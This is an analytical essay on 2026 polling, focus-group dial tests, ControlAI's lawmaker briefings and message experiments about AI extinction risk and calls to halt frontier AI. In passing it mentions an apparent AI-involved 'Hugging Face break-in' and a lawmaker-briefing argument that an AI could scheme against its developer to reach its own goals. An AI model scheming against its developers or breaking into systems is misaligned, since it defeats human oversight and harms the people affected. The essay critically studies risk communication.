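The share saying AI was advancing too quickly was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, but this doesn't show that the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation changed nobody's mind. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those with a view, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. That doesn't mean concern fell, because people who are unsure often choose the middle option when they have to choose something. Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The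 share expecting more harm was 53% in September, little changed from March. But someone can become much more worried about extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in daily life.

The wording of the Fox News question probably favored caution, because hardly anyone opposes being careful and the alternative gave only one reason for speed. Even so, only a fifth of voters chose racing to stay ahead of China, fewer than one would expect from how often politicians mention China. AP-NORC asked adults to rate priorities one at a time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so neither result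 measures how many would accept a pause that China ignored.

Poll questions that mention a drawback give better evidence of support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In Britain, YouGov found that 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release and 79% wanted a UK regulator for AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports these British figures, which come from research YouGov did with ControlAI, the campaign group that García Martínez, who wrote the paper, works for. The British and American majorities are almost the same size, but the American one is stronger evidence because its question mentioned slower development.

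The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) uses another good method, making voters choose between policies. In June, American voters picked mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative the institute offered, and having no regulation always lost. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose the alternatives, so its results call for some caution. But they fit with Quinnipiac's and suggest that voters want compulsory rules more than a halt.

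### What an answer to a pollster leaves open

People often agree with two statements that seem to conflict. In an Ipsos poll in March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). At least 42% therefore agreed with both. They may have meant that companies should slow down and everyone else should learn to use what already exists, which is a sensible view. Either figure alone would be a misleading guide to what those people want.

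The Future of Life Institute (2025) similarly found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favored slow, regulated development of advanced AI and just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause, so more than a third must have favored both. Majorities also thought that the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI were a good reason to develop it and that the risks were a good reason not to. These people have not yet weighed the benefits against the risks, and a speaker who cites only one of their views is likely to be asked about the other.

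A large majority in a poll doesn't show that people know much about AI. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and asked them whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%. Daily users of AI scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. People can have good reasons to want a dangerous industry regulated without knowing how its products work, as most of us do with aircraft. But opinions based on little knowledge may change when opponents spend money to change them.

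Worry about AI also covers several different fears. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When it asked which danger worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also mentioned the film *The Terminator*. A halt to frontier training would address some of these fears much better than others. For example, it would do little about criminals using existing models.

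*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, compares its staff with the public using surveys from August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. So when someone at Anthropic says there may be little time left to slow down, most listeners are probably imagining much slower progress than the speaker is. They might agree that development is too fast and still see no reason for emergency measures.

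Finally, polls about AI rarely show how much people care about it compared with other issues. Mousicos wrote a few days before the November midterm elections that fear of AI could affect who controlled Congress. That was possible, but 58% opposition to superintelligence is no evidence for it, because people can oppose something without basing their vote on it. Voters would also have struggled to choose a party based on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, 39% trusted neither and nearly one in five trusted both equally.

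### The dial tests of July and August 2026

Polls count opinions well but are poor at showing what changes them. The research firm Engagious tried to find out what does by running dial tests, in which people turn a dial to register their reactions as they hear a message, then discuss it as a group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

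Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it recommends a script with four steps:

1. Start with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Describe an emerging problem, using the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
3. Move on to future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or take control of others, and AI that threatens people by itself.
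4. Propose government measures, on the grounds that the leading companies are not taking safety seriously.

The order is based on a theory that people need to hear about problems they already recognise before they will trust the speaker on less familiar ones. Even if the order works, that doesn't settle whether it is honest for someone who mainly fears extinction to begin with data centres.

The fourth step contains six measures. The US Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report worrying incidents, and each company would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The federal government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres. None of these would pause frontier development, so people who accept the whole script, including a good deal of regulation,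 may still wonder why nobody just stops building AI.

The first version of the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six measures, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those measures therefore doesn't need the argument about extinction, but it is harder to see how anyone could win support for a worldwide halt without it.

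For the second round, Engagious replaced the three company heads with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect", and that what had seemed like conjecture or fearmongering in July became plausible to both conservatives and liberals. The firm had expected that it would need to mention present-day problems, but had not expected a real case of harm to matter so much.

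This makes sense because a warning from Altman depends on listeners trusting him, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners can be alarmed by an actual break-in at another company without trusting anyone who profits from AI.

The script also changed in other ways in the second round. It included an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the admission gave them a familiar point of reference. The script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the August script more persuasive. It is also unclear how alarmed people would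 have been if they had heard that OpenAI deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation. As in the first round, they liked specific measures much better than the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

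Conservatives were also more worried than liberals that China or another country would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that if America regulates itself, nothing will make China do the same. But most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so a speaker would have been wrong to take their objection to unilateral restraint as opposition to any restraint.

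Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, which claimed AI would bring longer lives, more food and a richer economy. Participants disbelieved many of its claims. They did not think AI was solving the problem of its own energy use, and AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children did not impress them. This is weak evidence that optimism fails, because Engagious itself describes the script's arguments as weak. A fair test would use a script written by supporters of rapid development. CBS News found that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI, so a more modest script about particular medical discoveries might have done much better.

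Engagious gives no dial scores or group sizes, so readers can't tell what it means by "sizable". Focus groups usually have about ten members, and one confident speaker can sway the others. The design also left out moderates, who may react differently from both conservatives and liberals. The tests are most useful as a source of ideas for randomized experiments, which can measure the effect of one change to a message at a time. They also reveal objections in participants' own words, which a poll with four fixed answers would miss.

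### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Elected officials are harder to survey than the public, and the best survey of those in the US is now old. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

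Officials of both parties expected AI to have similar effects but differed more over how to respond. As in the dial tests, their support varied by measure. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, and rules to ensure that AI in use is safe, robust and fair had 72%, but 58% opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about stopping frontier AI development.

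The change may have other causes, but it is large enough to suggest that a prominent event can change officials' views within a year, which bears on the claim that a pause is politically impossible. Only 30% of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Explaining the subject to officials could therefore give many of them information they say they lack.

### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

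ControlAI designed its campaign against superintelligence around that lack of knowledge. It asks lawmakers for a meeting, explains the risk of extinction and then asks them to publicly support its campaign. García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians this way between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

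She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. They have few staff and little time, and technology companies often lobby them about AI's benefits. Many found it refreshing to spend 45 minutes with someone who would answer what they called silly questions.

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the lawmaker will ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer. She starts with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of signatories, explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and pointing out Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. When the lawmaker asks why such people are worried, she makes the same point as MIRI, that developers grow AI systems and don't fully understand them. She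 compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe.

Lawmakers who sign will have to answer questions from colleagues and constituents in their own words, so García Martínez prefers a few memorable points to a dense argument. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same from meeting to meeting and uses the rest to try new examples. She follows up persistently and ends by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

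This use of company heads seems to conflict with the dial tests, where their warnings did not move conservatives. The two findings are consistent if listeners discount warnings from people who are selling AI unless others confirm them. The Engagious script used only men who run companies, while García Martínez shows lawmakers a long list that includes Altman, Amodei and scientists who have no AI company to promote. She is also there to answer objections.

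### What the signatures show

By mid-May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez and her colleagues had agreed to support the campaign. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, put the UK figure at about one in two. By then, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

The most detailed account is an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, who count 125 UK signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. This followed sixteen months of work by about three full-time advisers. According to the evaluation, about 48.5% of lawmakers who had a meeting went on to sign. That figure excludes anyone who already supported the campaign, and anyone who signed without a meeting or before it started.

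The exclusions are reasonable, but they suggest that many signatures did not result from briefings. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, 48.5% would be about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 obtained another way. Emails from constituents account for only five to ten. The other lawmakers may have signed after a written request or after hearing from a colleague, in which case the campaign worked well overall but often did not need a long conversation.

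The statement the lawmakers signed notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the UK to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI. It does not mention a pause or a prohibition, and a lawmaker could sign it while opposing both. The 125 signatures are therefore good evidence of support for regulation but only indirect evidence of support for stopping.

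People had warned ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything that mentioned extinction, but some did. A speaker who leaves the word out of a short answer to legislators for fear of ending the conversation is probably being too timid.

The 48.5% is hard to interpret because the lawmakers who agreed to meet were not a random sample. ControlAI approached every lawmaker in the UK, and its 125 signatories are about 8.9% of them. Those who met for 45 minutes were probably more curious or worried about AI than those who ignored the emails. Lawmakers also tend to recommend a meeting to colleagues who think as they do, which could explain part of the rise from one in three to one in two. The advisers also had more practice by then, and a longer list of existing supporters to show. A randomly chosen group of lawmakers would probably sign at a lower rate after one meeting.

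ControlAI has no comparison group either. Some lawmakers might have signed after a one-page letter or a briefing that never mentioned extinction. ControlAI could test this fairly easily by inviting lawmakers in a random order and, after a few months, comparing those already invited with those still waiting. It could also vary the opening of the briefing at random.

In place of a comparison group, lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judge its recruitment to be among the fastest for its resources. ControlAI has won roughly 94 parliamentarians a year, against about 45 a year since 2020 for Zero Hour, a small climate campaign. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year. ControlAI's Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the two houses, so it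 had about 46 members of the Commons after sixteen months, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge.

The People's Pledge had large advantages, including a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, whereas hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began. The evaluation rightly allows for that. But its ratings of how new each issue was, and how much each campaign asked of politicians, are judgements by people who were not independent. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. To their credit, the evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism. But their conclusion that giving ControlAI more money is among the best ways to reduce the risk of extinction goes well beyond what a count of signatures can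 support.

Signatures also overstate ControlAI's influence over the government. According to the same evaluation, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with UK ministers about AI from late 2024 through 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI has mostly recruited politicians outside the government. Some of them have secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. By early May 2026, the Commons had not considered the amendment.

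ControlAI's US figures mostly count staff. Its briefings to 90 or more congressional offices reached only 18 members of Congress in person, by lgonza's count. ControlAI now says it has briefed over 100 members and staff combined. Briefing staff is useful because they advise members, but it isn't the same as persuading a legislator to take a public position.

### What lawmakers object

Some of the UK parliamentarians thought AI was too weak to be dangerous. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone. She replies that a system only needs to work out that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach the system's own goal.

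Others suspected that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but points out that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and that employees have given up valuable shares to do the same. These examples are good evidence against the claim that every warning is marketing. They don't show that the warnings are correct, since people can sacrifice a lot for a mistaken belief.

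One parliamentarian was sure that if a company developed something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez advises asking whether boards always prevent harm, because most people quickly admit that boards don't. More pessimistic lawmakers said that if governments can't even get videos of suicides off the internet, they have no chance of managing something as powerful as AI. García Martínez agrees with them about social media and says this is why governments should act before the technology is released.

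Her reply answers the view that regulation can wait. But the pessimists also doubted whether governments could control technology companies at all, and acting sooner doesn't make a government more capable. A better answer would add that frontier AI depends on chips and large data centres, which are easier to inspect than social media.

American volunteers hear more objections. Torres (2026) offers them a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, made with material from ControlAI and PauseAI, with replies to eleven objections, including "sounds like science fiction", "more immediate problems" and "China won't cooperate". Its suggested reply on China is that everyone loses if any country builds superintelligence it can't control, that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons, and that 197 countries joined the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer.

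The nuclear example is stronger than the refrigerant one because it involved rivals who feared each other and could count each other's missiles. A well-informed staffer would probably notice that no government expected refrigerants to give it global dominance, and that manufacturers soon had substitutes for them.

The sheet is less careful about expert opinion. It tells volunteers to say that experts disagree about the size of the risk, within a range of 10% to 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%". But 10% is not a floor. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, only a little over half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. That result is alarming enough, and a lawmaker who checks the false claim may stop believing the rest of the briefing. The sheet also gives volunteers much better advice, which is to say "I don't know" when they don't know the answer.

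### "Who would make them?"

Polls, focus groups and briefings all point to a broad doubt that anyone could enforce the rules, and the worry about China is one form of it. Speakers prepare most for the question about China, but nobody has counted the questions that follow a first answer about stopping AI.

Polls show that many Americans distrust the government and the companies that would have to act. Pew found in 2026 that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 65% said the government has done too little to regulate AI. A third were not sure whether Washington or the states should take the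 lead.

In the dial tests, liberals asked who would regulate the regulators, conservatives distrusted the bureaucracy, and some conservative men asked who would make China keep an agreement. The British lawmakers who despaired of removing videos from the internet had much the same doubt. The lawmaker who trusted company boards, however, thought somebody was already in charge.

Distrust of company heads is nearly as common and appears in all three kinds of evidence. A speaker can often avoid it by citing an incident or an independent scientist instead of a company head. Questions about enforcement are harder to avoid because they apply to any proposal except leaving the companies alone. Saying "We need regulation" raises them immediately. A short answer is more likely to work if it names someone with the power to act. The UK amendment does this by allowing a minister to order a data centre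 to shut down.

The evidence suggests that many voters would accept a joint pause with China and want to hear how it would work. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she could not understand the argument "they're doing it, so we have to do it". The conservative men who worried about China mostly wanted a treaty. Neither they nor Stewart had to say what the United States should do if China refused to sign. Pollsters could learn a good deal by asking voters that question.

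## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers use message tests to find out whether an answer changes people's opinions. They show people a text or video and measure how their views differ afterwards. In the best tests, they assign people to messages at random and keep a control group that sees nothing or something neutral. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the message. Few studies of messages about AI risk meet that standard.

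### Headlines about extinction

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups read five headlines with their opening lines, which warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or praised AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

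The warnings made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. This effect is modest, roughly equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point. On a 10-point scale the rise was 0.31, but Hoes and Gilardi could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses they tested, 69 across the three experiments.

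Concern about present harms mostly did not fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The second experiment gave some support to the critics, because readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment the same rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies that the true effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range excludes a drop as large as the one in the second experiment, but not a small one.

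So speakers can mention extinction without much fear that their listeners will stop caring about deepfakes. The critics also complain, though, that talk of extinction draws money and official attention away from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle this. Survey respondents can worry about two things at once without giving anything up, but ministers have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked their questions straight after the headlines, so nobody knows how long the extra concern lasted.

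Neither researcher seems to have been trying to help the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts their finding but objects to Hoes calling the extinction threat "sci-fi doom" on social media, and takes the phrase as a sign that any bias was against such warnings.

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an older randomised study that did ask participants about a pause. The study was an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles or joined a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the risks, another on promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

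The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most. It also raised the share of people who rated the risk of extinction as "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, and the hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and their expectations about how effective regulation would be helped explain the hopeful article's success.

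If these results hold, a speaker who wants a pause should explain the danger, and one who wants regulation should spend more of the time explaining how it would work. But Johanna wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

Hopeful messages may also need to include a plan. *UK Compass*, which draws on a December 2025 survey of British adults, reports dial tests of five policy messages. People responded best when a message named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan scored well in the moment, but their scores fell sharply when people reflected on them. The messages dealt with different policies, so it is hard to separate the effect of their structure from that of their subject, but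 the finding fits voters' and lawmakers' doubts about enforcement.

### What a counterargument does

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives an idea of what can happen when somebody argues back, which nobody did with Hoes and Gilardi's participants. In 2024 AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

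In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed underneath. 21 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 surveys.

When AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average instead of falling. In the largest round, which had 500 participants, 20% raised their estimates (about 100 people), 15% lowered them (75 people) and 65% gave the same answer again. The average rise was about 1.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size between the number who went up and the number who went down roughly one time in fifteen. So a single unopposed argument had very little effect, and the list of counterarguments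 seems to have had more.

The evidence about counterarguments is weak because it comes from comparing small rounds of a survey that AI Impacts calls "scrappy". A better test would randomly assign people in the same round to see the counterarguments or not. The possibility should still worry anyone preparing a 30-second answer, because someone in the studio or committee room will usually raise the counterargument. One commenter on the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, hoping this would cancel the effect of mentioning it. AI Impacts has not reported trying this.

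People's answers also depended on whether they used a slider, a text box or a set of buttons showing ranges. People with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. An average estimate of extinction risk therefore means little unless the reader knows the answer format, and comparing averages across formats is risky.

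One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Asking people how compelling they find a message seems to be a poor way to learn whether it changes their minds.

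The argument from expert opinion did worst. This is surprising, since campaigners rely on it so much, but its wording may explain the result. Participants read that experts put a substantial chance on extinction, "e.g. 5%". Their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so for most of them the experts' figure was reassuring. The list of signatories that García Martínez hands to lawmakers avoids this problem because it contains no figure. Only about 45 people read each argument in the largest round, so the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat.

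### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe not to start with it. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

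The experiment used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the best and the worst of the four. A message does well if people pick it as the best more often than as the worst. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so large gaps in the ranking are unlikely to be due to luck.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second, and the three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk ranked last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

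Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about jobs and children have the most potential to "mobilize" people. They say they wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But they also describe the task as choosing the most and least compelling messages, which is a different question and, as the dummy argument about music suggests, a less useful one. Either way, people only predicted or judged their reactions, and had no chance to sign anything.

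MaxDiff also can't measure whether a message works at all. Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the totals are always equal and some theme has to come last. Jobs could finish first and extinction last whether all 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. It would have helped to include a control group that saw no message and to end with a real petition.

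Their focus groups also revealed a serious problem with the winning theme, which is supposed to produce political action. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People may rank extinction low without finding it implausible. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why 31.2% of respondents disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, by a wide margin, was that other problems matter more. People who think this will rank extinction lower whenever they have to compare it with job losses, even if they would support measures against both.

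Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and they engage less with dangers far from their own experience. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to AI. Johanna's results also count somewhat against the first reason, because the frightening article about catastrophe raised both concern and support for a pause.

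The third reason has better support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war. They attribute its success to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, having lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, even an enormous danger can move people who have something real to compare it with.

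In October 2025, people had little to compare a loss of control with. The Hugging Face break-in, which made the danger more plausible to people in Engagious' dial tests, happened nine months later. People might rank extinction higher in a repeat of the MaxDiff test today, especially if one of the messages described the break-in.

The only strategic advice the test supports is that a campaigner with one sentence to catch a stranger's attention should probably mention jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits, safety testing before release and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that this might fail, and that campaigns could stall at parental controls and age limits for chatbots. Even the measures they hope for would not halt frontier development. People who ask why nobody just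 stops building AI have usually brought up catastrophe themselves, so an answer about jobs changes the subject.

### Before-and-after studies

Several studies compare people's views before and after a message, without a control group. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in one part of a larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read packets of articles about AI and answer questions before and afterwards. They kept the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test. They mainly tested whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think". It made little or no difference, which should reassure speakers who can't avoid such words in a short answer.

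They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet, to check that one session of reading could change views at all. It contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large harms, including a warning that AI may "soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if views changed as if they stayed the same. The factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. The result was inconclusive on fear of losing control of AI, the main reason people give for wanting to stop building it.

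The finding about AI's effect on society is convincing, because people answered the same question twice within an hour or so and little else happened in between. The finding about safety testing is weaker, because Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions before the reading and a different set afterwards, in the same order for everybody. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The other 718 participants read neutral articles and answered the same two sets, so they would make a good control group, but the published analysis compares the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

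Self-selection is a bigger problem in Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

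The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median person only had to move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" to produce this change. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. If everyone else in the room kept the same estimate, the average rise in the room was only about three points.

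The question also told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded", so the 70% estimates the risk if nobody stops them. Quoting it as the overall chance that AI will destroy humanity omits the condition that matters most to an argument about stopping.

People who attend a talk about human extinction are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Some of that gap may reflect two years of progress in AI, but much of it is probably due to self-selection. Kestin and Soares point out that attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. A second group, randomly assigned to a talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated,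 would have shown how much of the change came from the arguments.

Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The expert group is too small to show anything, but it makes sense that people with less settled views would move more. Unlike in AI Impacts' first round, estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments. Soares was there to answer them, roughly as the commenter on AI Impacts' post had recommended.

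Noah Wilson used an even weaker design for the pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*. He recruited 20 friends and relatives and paid 80 strangers online. Each read one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Reading took about three minutes on average. Wilson then asked participants how the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Seventy-nine of the 100 said they were more concerned, and about as many said they supported regulation more.

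Wilson didn't measure people's views before they read the texts, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Both problems weaken his claim that the study is definitive evidence that short texts can change people's views. In AI Impacts' main round, where people gave an estimate before and after reading, only 20% raised theirs. The texts and questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 79% and 20% is a good reason to distrust studies that ask people whether they changed their minds.

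Wilson also misreads a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 as evidence that the material had a moderate effect on concern. As he calculated it, *f* measures how much the four texts differ from one another, so it can't show the effect of reading any of them. Those differences were not statistically significant. The story about a gradual loss of control had the highest average and the text about literal goals the lowest, which is a reason to test them again with more people.

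### Why frank briefings can still win signatures

Extinction was the weakest theme in the MaxDiff test. But of the British lawmakers who had not already signed a statement mentioning extinction when they met ControlAI, nearly half went on to support it. The researchers and the campaigners were measuring very different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

| Who delivered the message | Contact | Could anyone answer objections? | What counted as success |
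|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages, four at a time | No | Picking the message as the best of four |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with opening lines | No | A higher rating of the risk |
| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from three articles | No | Different answers after reading |
| Kestin and Soares | About an hour in a lecture hall | Yes | A higher estimate of the risk |
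| ControlAI | A 45-minute meeting and follow-up | Yes | A public signature |

The time available probably explains part of the difference. A single sentence can't explain how AI could kill everyone, whereas García Martínez has most of an hour and can answer each doubt as it comes up. If unanswered counterarguments weaken a message as much as AI Impacts' first round suggests, being able to reply may matter more than the choice of theme.

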